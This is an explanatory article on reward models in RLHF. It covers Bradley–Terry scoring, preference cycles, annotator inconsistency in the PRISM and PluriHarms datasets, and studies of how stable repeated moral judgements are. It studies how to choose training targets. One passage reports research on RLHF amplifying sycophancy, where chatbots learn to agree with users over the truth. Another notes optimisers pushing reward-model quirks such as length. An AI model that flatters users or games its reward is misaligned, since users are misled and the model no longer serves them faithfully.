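# Which human preferences should a reward model learn: first judgements or reconsidered ones?

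## How reward models learn from human comparisons

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher for responses people prefer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models when nobody can write a rule that decides, for example, which of two poems is better, which explanation is clearer, or whether a refusal was too curt. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It uses a large set of pairwise judgements, in each of which a person compared two responses and picked the better one.

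People's choices between responses are not always consistent. The same annotator (a person who labels data) may prefer one response to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, and some people who notice such a contradiction change their answers. A developer then has to decide whether the training target, which the reward model learns to predict, should be the original answers or the revised ones. How much that decision matters depends on the method used to turn comparisons into scores.

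### From a choice to a score

Training starts with a language model that has first learned to predict text, then learned from example conversations to follow instructions. Developers have it write two responses to the same prompt. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on RLHF gives an example in which the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the other is a vague remark about light, the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the first, and the dataset gains one row containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

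The reward model is usually a language model too. Developers attach a small extra layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of a response into one number, r, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes. No annotator ever supplies a value for r. They only say which of two responses is better, so developers need a rule that links a pair of scores to a choice. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

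P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A's score exceeds B's by 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%; a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same result as scores of −2 and −3. A score therefore has no natural zero, and a high score does not mean that a response is good, since the chosen response in a pair may be the less wrong of two bad ones.

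To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted each recorded choice:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when they tie, and 1.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point lower. Each training step raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, and the change is larger the more the annotator's choice conflicts with the current scores.

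Suppose a hundred annotators judge one pair and 73 of them choose A. The loss is then lowest at a reward gap of about 1. The model thus converts how often people choose a response into how much better it is, and this conversion can be wrong. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that an even split of votes has two possible explanations. The two responses may be about equally good, or one may be much better for a reason that is hard to spot in the time available, as when a fluent answer is subtly misleading. The Bradley–Terry fit returns a gap near zero in both cases.

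### How the score steers training

Once the reward model exists, the annotators can go home. The language model writes responses to a fresh supply of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The quantity it maximises is

average reward − β × D_KL(new model ‖ starting model),

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution of responses has moved from that of the model before this stage, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the language model from wandering off into strange text that happens to score well.

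Developers can use the same scores in simpler ways. In rejection sampling, they generate perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt, keep the one with the highest score, and train the language model on the responses they kept. In best-of-N sampling, they skip the training and show the user the top-scoring response. Lambert compares the reward model in RLHF to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that developers estimate the reward from people's choices instead of having it fixed by rules, as in a board game.

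A reward model scores far more text than any annotator will read. If the training target contains a quirk, such as a preference for length that annotators would reject on reflection, the optimiser pushes towards longer answers on every prompt. The penalty limits the size of that push but doesn't change its direction.

### Cycles

If an annotator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, those preferences form a cycle. They break transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. No rewards r_A, r_B, and r_C can match all three choices, because the first two require r_A > r_B > r_C and the last requires r_C > r_A.

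The obstacle concerns frequencies as well as single choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model the log odds of a choice (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the opposite choice) equal the score gap, and score gaps cancel around a loop:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0.

Xing proves that the converse also holds, so if the observed log odds sum to zero around every loop, then scores exist that reproduce them exactly. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) gives an equivalent condition called the product rule, which requires the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A to be exactly as probable as the reverse cycle. An annotator who always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A violates this rule, because they never produce the reverse cycle.

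When no scores fit all the choices, training returns the scores with the lowest loss. If the three choices appear equally often in the data, the total loss is the sum of −log σ over three score gaps that must add to zero. Because −log σ curves upwards everywhere, the sum is smallest when the gaps are equal, and three equal numbers that add to zero are all zero. The fit therefore gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for each pair, with a loss of 0.69 per comparison, the same as guessing. Someone who would choose A over B every day for a year gets the same three scores as someone who tosses a coin each time.

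Milder inconsistencies also cause problems. One of Xing's worked examples can be scaled so that about 60% of choices favour A over B, 60% favour A over C, and 88% favour B over C. The majority in each comparison supports the order A, B, C, but the fitted scores rank B first because its large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

Xing tested for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of two language models. Dropping ties and sparsely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with the average of 2.5% that sampling noise alone would produce (p = 0.008). This misfit is real but small, and the evidence for it weakens to p = 0.06 if ties count as half a win for each side. It also reveals little about individuals, since the votes pool many people and prompts, and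 a crowd can produce a cycle even if each member has a consistent ranking. The evidence for cycles within one person's choices comes from psychology and economics, where *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) describes them as well documented but of disputed frequency.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) represents each response by several numbers instead of a single score, which lets a model predict cyclic preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model predicts poorly. This is useful if the cycle is part of what the person wants, but if the cycle is a mistake, the more flexible model will learn the mistake more accurately.

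### How developers collect comparisons now

Much of the data comes from paid workers. According to Lambert, AI companies in 2026 buy comparisons from specialised vendors and agree on long written instructions with them. A smaller contract, worth around $500,000, might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer expects to throw away a good part of the early batches. Other comparisons come from ordinary users, for instance when ChatGPT users choose the better of two answers shown side by side.

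The forms differ in what they let people express. A common five-point scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used an eight-point scale in its early work, which has no midpoint, so annotators had to favor one response. Developers usually reduce the answer to chosen and rejected before training, which discards most of this detail. Meta's Llama 2 developers instead added a margin to the loss so that strong preferences would produce wider gaps between the two responses' scores. Lambert reports that they removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. With or without a margin, a single row of data doesn't show whether the annotator would answer the same way again.

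Language models now do a lot of the judging as well. A developer shows an AI judge the prompt and both responses and asks it to name the better one, sometimes using a written list of principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Developers use AI judges mostly because they are cheaper. Lambert puts a human comparison at $1 to more than $10 and an AI comparison at under one cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but not very biased, while AI data are the reverse. Some studies recommend sending most comparisons to AI judges and the hard ones to people. The leading companies don't disclose what mix they use, though they still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

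AI judges also produce cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found them in GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, more often when the models being compared were close in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced more cycles than GPT-4-Turbo. Both judges are old by now, and the rates may well have fallen. But even with cheaper AI labels, developers still have to decide which human answers to aim for. The comparisons that still go to people may be the hard ones, and people are likely to waver most on those.

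### One annotator, three datasets

The usual practice assumes that the annotator has a stable preference between the two responses and that one answer per pair captures it. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, traces the appeal of a single score to a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947, which shows that one utility function can represent all of a person's preferences if they obey a few rules of consistent choice, or axioms, such as transitivity. He thinks essentially none of the axioms holds in RLHF, where preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on framing. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report systematic inconsistency among annotators in two datasets, but accept that the usual assumptions are plausible for many tasks, particularly when one response is clearly better.

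Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to lend money to a brother who never repaid the last loan. Response A is short and kind, B is blunt, and C is long and thorough. An annotator prefers A to B because it is kinder, B to C because it gets to the point, and C to A because it covers more. Each choice makes sense on its own, but together they form a cycle. These choices are her first judgements, the ones she made before any review.

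Two weeks later the developer asks her the same three questions without showing her the earlier answers. This time she prefers A to C. In a later session the developer shows her her first judgements side by side, points out the contradiction, and invites her to change any of them or none. She decides that thoroughness matters most when money and family are involved, and switches from B to C. All three of her answers after this review, including the two she left unchanged, are her reconsidered judgements.

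| Comparison | First judgements | Same questions again | Reconsidered judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | A | A |
| B or C | B | B | C |
| A or C | C | A | C |
| Ranking | none | A, B, C | C, A, B |

A reward model trained on the first column scores the three responses equally. One trained on the second scores the short, kind answer highest, and one trained on the third scores the long, thorough answer highest. With enough annotators like her, the choice of column would noticeably change a chatbot's manner.

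The first column costs the least to collect, and nobody has told the annotator that anything was wrong with her answers. The third contains answers she can give a reason for, but the procedure that produced them practically invited her to change them. The middle column is useful even if nobody wants to train on it, because it shows how much her answers change when the developer merely asks again. Without it, the developer can't tell whether the contradiction contributed to her revision.

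Pooling the first two columns treats her change of answer on A and C as noise. Because her other answers place B between A and C, the fitted scores predict that she will prefer A to C about 82% of the time, even though she split evenly on that pair.

The training loss can't show whether the reconsidered ranking is better either. Reversing any one of her three first judgements would break the cycle, and each reversal puts a different response on top. The cycle held the loss at 0.69, but a reward model can fit any of the three resulting rankings with a loss close to zero, even if the judgement to reverse was chosen at random. Any justification for ranking C first must therefore come from her reason for changing her answer.

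## What a single judgement measures

Annotators have to choose a response even when they have no preference. One who picks the short, kind response may have valued kindness in advice for years, may have formed that preference while reading, may have misread the instructions, or may not care which response the chatbot gives. Each case adds the same row to the dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out which of these explains a choice before deciding how to combine the rows. They sort answers into four kinds, with tests and a remedy for each.

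### Four kinds of answer

Non-attitudes are answers from people who have no opinion on the question. For example, one annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Scores this far apart probably don't reflect an opinion about the reply. Ghafouri and colleagues would drop such answers or give them less weight.

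People form constructed preferences while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind at that moment. Another annotator scored a chatbot's neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, giving it 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. A neutral answer can seem balanced or evasive, and the score probably depended on how it struck the annotator at the time. Scores like these carry some information about what the annotator cares about. The remedy is to ask better questions, for instance by having annotators rate accuracy and tone separately, and to interpret existing scores with caution.

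A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task or in the way the annotator carried it out. One chatbot repeated the user's sentence back, and an annotator scored this response 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. The 1 is fair, but the 47 suggests that the annotator hadn't read the response. Vague criteria cause subtler artefacts. If some annotators take "helpful" to mean informative and others take it to mean emotionally supportive, they are answering different questions. Developers should deal with artefacts by fixing the instructions or screening the annotators.

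Genuine preferences reflect what the annotator values, though they needn't be fully formed. An example is someone who scored a chatbot 63 and then 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person. Ghafouri and colleagues would train on genuine preferences and preserve the differences between people who hold them.

| Kind of answer | Main test | Warning sign | Proposed handling |
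|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Repeat the item in a later session | Answers match about as often as chance | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | Reword the item, keeping its meaning | Answers follow the wording | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Swap the order of the responses; check what the criterion means to people | Answers follow position, or people read the criterion differently | Fix the task or screen annotators |
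| Genuine preference | All of these, plus related items | None: answers hold up and fit together | Use for training; keep differences between people |

For pairwise judgements, the repetition test measures how often an annotator picks the same response when shown the same pair again. Random choice would produce a rate near 50%. Checking whether annotators give words the same meaning requires other methods, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every repetition test. Developers can interview annotators, or check whether groups with similar views overall still answer particular items differently.

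Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items adds only $250 to a $5,000 job, and they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. That is enough to catch someone who clicks at random, but an annotator whose true rate of self-agreement is 75% could easily score 65% or 85% on 20 repeats. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) considers tying annotators' pay to how often they agree with themselves, and shows that repeats can be more informative than checks against an expert if careful annotators rarely contradict themselves.

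### What repetition can and cannot detect

The idea of a non-attitude comes from political science. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that when interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions about two years apart, only about 65% stayed on the same side of a typical issue, compared with the 50% expected by chance. He concluded that a minority held fixed views and most of the others answered more or less at random. For example, if 30% of people always repeat their answer and 70% choose a side at random each time, the expected agreement is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 65%.

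*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 reply that used the same surveys, rejects the conclusion that only 20 to 30% of the public had true attitudes. It does so partly by defining an attitude in a way that allows answers to vary from one occasion to the next. The 65% is also consistent with that view. If each person leans towards one side and gives that answer 77% of the time, two answers from the same person match with probability 0.77² + 0.23², which is again about 65%.

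Asking a third time doesn't distinguish the two populations, because 47.5% of people in each would give the same answer all three times. With a fourth asking, the predictions differ only slightly. 39% would give the same answer every time in the mixture of fixed views and coin tosses, compared with 36% in the population of leaners. So a developer who repeats comparisons can find out that answers are unstable, but needs a lot of data to learn whether unstable annotators have no preference or a weak one. The developer also has to consider the content of the item, as with the greeting.

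### Inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two datasets in which the same person had rated very similar items. The first is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Participants scored each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software converted this to a number from 1 to 100 that they did not see. The second is *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Both datasets contain scores, so they are only indirect evidence about pairwise judgements.

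This analysis counts a pair of similar items as inconsistent if one person's scores for them differ by 15 points or more, with similarity measured by a language model. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. An appendix gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 55% of 43,933 pairs, evidently from a wider pool.

These counts include differences that an annotator could easily defend. The two responses were identical in only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs and differed at least slightly in the other 71. Only 44 of the 65 identical pairs came from the same model. PluriHarms has a similar problem, because the 673 observations come from just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt asks for something worse than the other. By the paper's classification, the annotator gave the worse prompt the higher score in about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies,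 as Ghafouri and colleagues thought they should.

Stricter comparisons give better evidence. In the three PluriHarms pairs that differ only in wording, 16.7% of the annotators' paired scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the same request. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some readers may find "ignoring alarms" worse than "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms", but that difference in wording hardly justifies a gap of 100 points. In the four pairs where one prompt was worse, 7.9% of the paired scores rated the worse prompt as less harmful by more than 15 points.

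Ghafouri and colleagues also sorted the 44 strictest PRISM cases by hand. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because all 44 cases were already inconsistent, these proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole. The sorting also depended on whether the researchers could imagine someone having a preference about the content, which helps explain why they classed all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes.

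Identical responses may have been shown alongside different alternatives. PRISM participants saw up to four responses to an opening prompt, and a plain "Hi there!" might deserve a lower score next to three warmer greetings. Matching the prompt, response and model doesn't control for this. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that the slider adds noise within a person's ratings, because scoring is harder than choosing.

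### Which way inconsistency leaned

Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators with inconsistent ratings in PluriHarms also judged prompts to be less harmful, so their errors may not cancel out when ratings are averaged. They report in their introduction that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points and flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

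The detailed results are less dramatic. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall mean by about 6.6 points. To label each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and called the prompt harmful if most rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed the labels of 11 prompts. The headline figure appears to be the sum of the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

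Li and colleagues also chose contentious prompts. They aimed for 64% to fall in the three middle levels of an eleven-level harm scale, where a modest shift in ratings can easily change the majority judgement. A dataset with a larger share of clear cases would probably show fewer flips.

There is a deeper difficulty with the lean itself. To sort annotators into halves, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure, which doesn't involve repeated or near-identical items. They grouped prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated

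inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random sample of that person's ratings.

A ratio near 1 means that a prompt's theme does little to predict how the person will rate it. But prompts on one theme can range from mild to dangerous. Someone who rates every prompt about children at 90 will have a low ratio, while someone who gives 10 to an innocent question and 100 to a dangerous one will have a high one. So the measure may partly separate people who judge by topic from people who judge by severity. People who condemn whole topics would also give higher average ratings, which could produce the reported lean even if everyone answered carefully.

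### What filtering would remove

Ghafouri and colleagues concede that consistency isn't enough for validity. An annotator who always chooses the longer response will still do so when a comparison is repeated, reworded or shown in the opposite order. A filter based on those tests would keep this annotator and might give their answers extra weight. If consistency also determines pay, annotators have a reason to adopt a rule like this.

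The same filter can remove people with mixed views. The annotator who wavered over the loan to the brother cared about kindness, brevity and thoroughness, and prioritised different ones on different days. Dropping annotators like her would leave those who care about only one of these or always rank them the same way. A reward model trained on the remaining answers would make more confident predictions, but partly because people with mixed views had been excluded. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting improves reward models. They also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predict inconsistency, so developers can't avoid the problem by selecting annotators on those traits.

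Another way to treat the wavering annotator is the economists' random-utility model, in which each choice reflects a preference plus a random component. How often she chooses A over B measures how strongly she prefers A, so choosing A 75% of the time indicates a weak preference. The Bradley–Terry model is a random-utility model, and it converts 75% into a reward gap of log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. On this account, her occasional choices of B need no correction because they are part of what the reward model should learn.

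A small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) fits this reading. Ten people repeated comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response 74% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 59% if they had called it slightly better. Weaker preferences should change more often, but ten people are too few to establish the rates.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept the random-utility reading for preferences that vary because people weigh legitimate considerations differently. They object that this reading treats two other cases the same way. One is the non-attitude, where someone answers without having an opinion. If these people toss a coin, their answers shrink the reward gap between two responses but don't reverse it. Suppose 60% of answers come from people who choose response A over response B nine times in ten, and the rest are coin tosses. A then gets 74% of the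 choices, and the fitted gap is about 1.0, compared with 2.2 if only the people with an opinion had answered.

The other case, in which choices follow a feature unrelated to quality, does more damage. An annotator who always picks the response on the left will choose A 75% of the time if the interface puts A on the left 75% of the time. The reward model will fit the same gap of 1.1, and nobody can tell from the frequency alone that the annotator was choosing by screen position.

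### The case for many first judgements

If errors in first judgements are mostly independent, developers can reduce them by collecting more answers. Suppose A is the response that annotators would choose with ample time and full information, and each of them picks it in a quick comparison with probability p. The majority of five independent annotators picks A with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

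With p = 0.7, this comes to 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, or 84%. A majority vote of five hasty annotators is therefore more reliable than any one of them, even without anyone reviewing their judgement.

| Annotators | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

*Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives a bound on how quickly majority voting removes errors as annotators are added. If annotators are wrong 30% of the time on average, the majority of n annotators is wrong with probability at most 2e^(−0.08n), which is less than one in a thousand for 100 annotators.

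A developer also doesn't need to collect five votes on each pair. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) argues that when examples are cheap and annotations expensive, it is better to label many examples once than a few examples repeatedly, provided that annotators are good enough. A reward model can then average across pairs, since a mistake about one poem can offset a mistake about another. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), reward models' performance held up when researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a substantial share of rows, selected at random. On one dataset, swapping 30% of rows even improved calibration, cutting the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086.

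Another advantage of first judgements is that annotators can make them without influencing each other. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with PhDs ranked research reports separately and agreed 63% of the time. After they discussed the cases where they differed, agreement rose to about 85%. Some of that rise may come from annotators spotting real mistakes, but the discussion was meant to produce a consensus, so some may come from annotators giving way. Rankings that come out of the same discussion are also no longer independent pieces of evidence.

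All this depends on most annotators being right. *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014) states this as a formal assumption, under which the true label is the one most of an ideal crowd would choose. If a shared bias lowers each annotator's chance of being right to 0.4, the majority of five is right only 32% of the time. Adding annotators makes the problem worse, as the right-hand column of the table shows. So does training on more rows if the bias favours the same kind of response throughout the dataset.

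Such biases are plausible in comparisons of chatbot responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses choices between a response that agrees with the user's stated view and one that is true. If annotators tend to reward agreement, the reward model can pass that tendency on to the chatbot. The paper conjectures that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, as in PRISM. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions change annotators' state in similar ways, so that their errors become correlated. Neither paper gives a reason to expect annotators to be wrong 60% of the time on ordinary comparisons, but both suggest that this could happen on particular kinds of prompt, where a high average accuracy would hide it.

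According to *JABER* (2026), AI judges that share training data or prompts also tend to make similar errors, so many verdicts may contain much less independent evidence than their number suggests. A standard formula for the effective number of judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, five judges are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to about 3.3.

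Agreement between annotators can't rule out a shared bias either. *DMoERM* (2024) puts typical agreement in human preference data at 60 to 75%. Two independent annotators will agree on about 60% of pairs whether each is right 72% of the time or 28% of the time. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to vary the conditions of the judgement, such as the order of the responses or the time allowed, and check whether the majority preference changes.

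## Whether people give the same answer when asked again

Several studies have tested how stable pairwise judgements are by asking people repeatedly, over a week or two, which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients are hypothetical, but the answers have the same form as the comparisons used to train a reward model. Like the question about the loan, these choices require people to weigh one good reason against another.

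Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, studied fewer than 50 people at a time. On average, people changed their answers to controversial cases about 10 to 18% of the time when asked again. The spread was 14 to 15 points, so some people rarely changed their answers and others often did. Changes were more common on cases that people found difficult or took longer to answer. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, then ran a similar study with many more participants and tested how well models trained on the answers could predict each person's responses.

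### Sixty choices a session

The larger study recruited 1,410 people and invited them to five sessions, up to three days apart. In each session, they chose 60 times which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient: child dependents, years of life the transplant would add, years on the waiting list, weekly hours of work possible afterwards, drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, weight, and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. A session lasted about 22 minutes, which leaves at most about 22 seconds per choice.

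Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the side on which each patient appeared, so that people wouldn't recognise the case. Shuffling the sides also makes the preferences of anyone who always picks the patient on the left look unstable.

The repeated cases ranged from easy to hard. In one easy case, Patient B had the advantage on seven of the eight facts, and Patient A's only advantage was gaining 15 years of life instead of 10. In a harder case, A had waited seven years to B's three, and had a normal weight while B was underweight. But B had two dependents to A's none, and a lower chance of rejection. The other four facts were the same for both.

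The results cover only the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, and 132 of them completed all five. People who return several times for $12 an hour may well be more careful than those who drop out. If so, the study understates how often people in general change their answers.

### Changed answers and changed rules

Response instability is how often a person departs from their own usual answer to the same case:

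response instability = 1 − (times the person chose their usual patient / times they saw the case).

The usual patient is whichever one the person chose at least half the time. Someone who picks Patient A in eight of ten showings has a response instability of 20%. Someone choosing at random would average about 34% over the six showings in three sessions and 38% over the ten showings in five. These averages are below 50% because one patient usually comes out ahead by luck over a few showings. An instability of 20% is therefore more than half of what random choice would produce.

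Model instability is a change in the rule that best describes a person's choices. For each participant and session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that gives each of the eight facts a weight. They then had the models from two sessions predict the person's choice in 10,000 random comparisons and calculated

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

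If the rules from two sessions agree on 80% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Identical rules score 1, and a low score indicates model instability.

Either kind of instability can occur without the other. Suppose a participant always gives waiting time and dependents the same weights, and those weights make the harder case a near tie. She may choose A on Monday and B on Thursday, even though her rule hasn't changed. Another participant decides by waiting time in the first session and by dependents in the last. In the easy case, B has waited longer and has more dependents, so he chooses B every time and his answers don't show that his rule changed.

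But he would switch on the harder case, where waiting time favours A and dependents favour B. This is one reason the two measures are correlated across participants (0.65). Another is that sixty answers are few for estimating eight weights, so the fitted rule will change between sessions even if the person's own rule doesn't, and it will change more for people whose answers are erratic. Some of what the study calls model instability is therefore probably due to the same inconsistent answers it counts as response instability.

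### How often answers changed

On average, people departed from their usual choice about 6 to 20% of the time, and least often on the two easiest cases. Under the Bradley–Terry model, choosing the usual patient 94% of the time would imply a score gap of about 2.8 between the two patients, while doing so 80% of the time would imply a gap of 1.4.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small retest of chatbot comparisons in which people preferred the same response 68% of the time overall. The kidney study instead counts how often people depart from their usual choice. If someone does so 20% of the time, as in the harder kidney cases, two of their answers will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. So judgements of personal chatbot answers may be about as unstable as judgements of those kidney cases. Because of the retest, the researchers kept only the strong preferences for their reward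 model, which makes the data cleaner but leaves out the close comparisons.

Keswani and colleagues found three things associated with less stable responses. The first was difficulty, which they measured by how close the two patients' scores were under the person's own fitted rule. The second was relying on more facts. They estimate that someone who weighs two facts equally is about 8 percentage points less stable than someone who uses only one, if difficulty and speed are the same. The third was answering slowly, with stability about 8 points lower at a person's slowest pace than at their fastest.

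They conclude that the instability is more than random noise, since it depends on how people decide. The link between instability and difficulty is weak support for this, because the random component in a random-utility model would also reverse close choices far more often than lopsided ones.

The link with response time also doesn't show that thinking longer makes people less likely to give the same answer again, because people both take longer and waver more on hard cases. The estimate adjusts for difficulty, but only as measured by a weighted sum of eight facts, and a case can feel hard for other reasons.

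There is better evidence of change over time. The further apart two sessions were, the less their fitted rules agreed. The correlation between model stability and elapsed time was −0.12, although the paper's text mistakenly describes it as positive while a caption correctly describes it as negative. Constant noise would make the rules disagree equally however far apart the sessions were, so something about people's answers did change. But the correlation is small, and growing carelessness could produce it as easily as a change of mind.

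### Four groups of participants

To look for different kinds of change, Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on each measure. This produced four groups.

| Answers | Fitted rule | People | How the rule developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Simple at the start and simpler later |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More complex at the start, then simpler |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Complex throughout, with little change |
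| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Most complex; weights moved between sessions |

People with stable answers relied more and more on the fact that mattered most to them. Someone who began by considering dependents, life expectancy and waiting time might end up deciding mostly by life expectancy. Those whose fitted rules were unstable also gave less weight to their second most important fact over the sessions.

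The 55 people with unstable answers but stable rules kept using many facts in much the same way, and the study found no significant trend towards simpler rules. These people fit the random-utility account well. When someone takes many considerations seriously, the reasons on each side often nearly balance, and small influences can then decide the choice.

The people whose answers and rules were both unstable used the most facts and changed the weights most. They also answered faster than the group with unstable answers and stable rules, which suggests they deliberated less. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they either treat each case on its own, without trying to be consistent, or answer more randomly than others. The total change in their weights correlates at 0.74 with the session number, but this total is a sum of squared changes, so it would rise over time in any group. It rose further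 in this group than in the others, which is more informative than the correlation.

A median split classes about half of the participants as unstable however stable everyone is, and it can put two people with almost identical scores in different groups. As defined, the model-stability score also depends on how many sessions a participant completed, because it adds up the agreement between consecutive sessions. Three sessions give two terms to add, and five give four. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, people who completed fewer sessions would tend to count as unstable for that reason alone. It is safer to read the four patterns as descriptions of how choices can change than as four types of person.

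### Predicting people who change

The study then trained AI models to predict the participants' choices. Two methods used a separate model for each person, one of which used a neural network based on the Bradley–Terry model. A third method fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old language model, on half of everyone's answers, pooled together.

All three did worst on the people who were unstable on both measures. The Bradley–Terry network's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the people who were stable on both, and the pooled GPT-2 model's was 5 points higher.

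People's answers are harder to predict when they are inconsistent, whatever the cause. Suppose a model correctly predicts which patient a person usually chooses for each case. If the person chooses differently 20% of the time, the model will be wrong 20% of the time. A higher error rate therefore doesn't show that the model has learned the wrong preference or that the person's values have changed since training.

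Unexpectedly, the pooled model's error rate was 3 points higher for the people who were stable on both measures than for the two mixed groups. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to training on the whole population, which makes a model worse at predicting individuals. A person who always decides by the number of dependents is easy to predict from their own past choices, but not from the choices of people who mostly use other criteria. Developers usually pool annotators' data when they train a reward model, so selecting consistent annotators may not make that data much easier to fit.

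For people who were unstable on both measures, three of the four networks trained on a single session also made significantly more errors the more time had passed since that session. The exception was the network trained on the second session (p = 0.06). An appendix shows that errors also rose for people who were stable on both measures. After training on the second session, errors rose faster for these stable people than for the unstable ones. The rising errors and the falling agreement between sessions are hard to explain by constant noise, but they are what one would expect if people either changed their minds or stopped trying as hard.

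### Fatigue or a settled view

Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations for why people with stable answers came to use fewer facts. Participants may have become mentally tired and saved effort by looking only at what mattered most to them, or they may have been forming their preferences as they went and worked out what they cared about by the later sessions. The developer should prefer the early answers if participants were tired, because they still considered everything on the screen at that stage, but the later answers represent them better if they had reached a settled view.

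Some details of the study are relevant here but don't settle the question. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, so tiredness from one should have passed by the next, and any fatigue effect would have to be something more like growing boredom with the task. At the end, the researchers asked people who had completed all five sessions how much each fact had influenced them. The people with stable answers rated more facts as important than their choices reflected. They may have been taking a shortcut that left out things they cared about, or they may have simplified their rule without noticing. The difference from the other groups was borderline (p = 0.05), and it didn't appear when participants ranked the facts or described their strategy in their own words.

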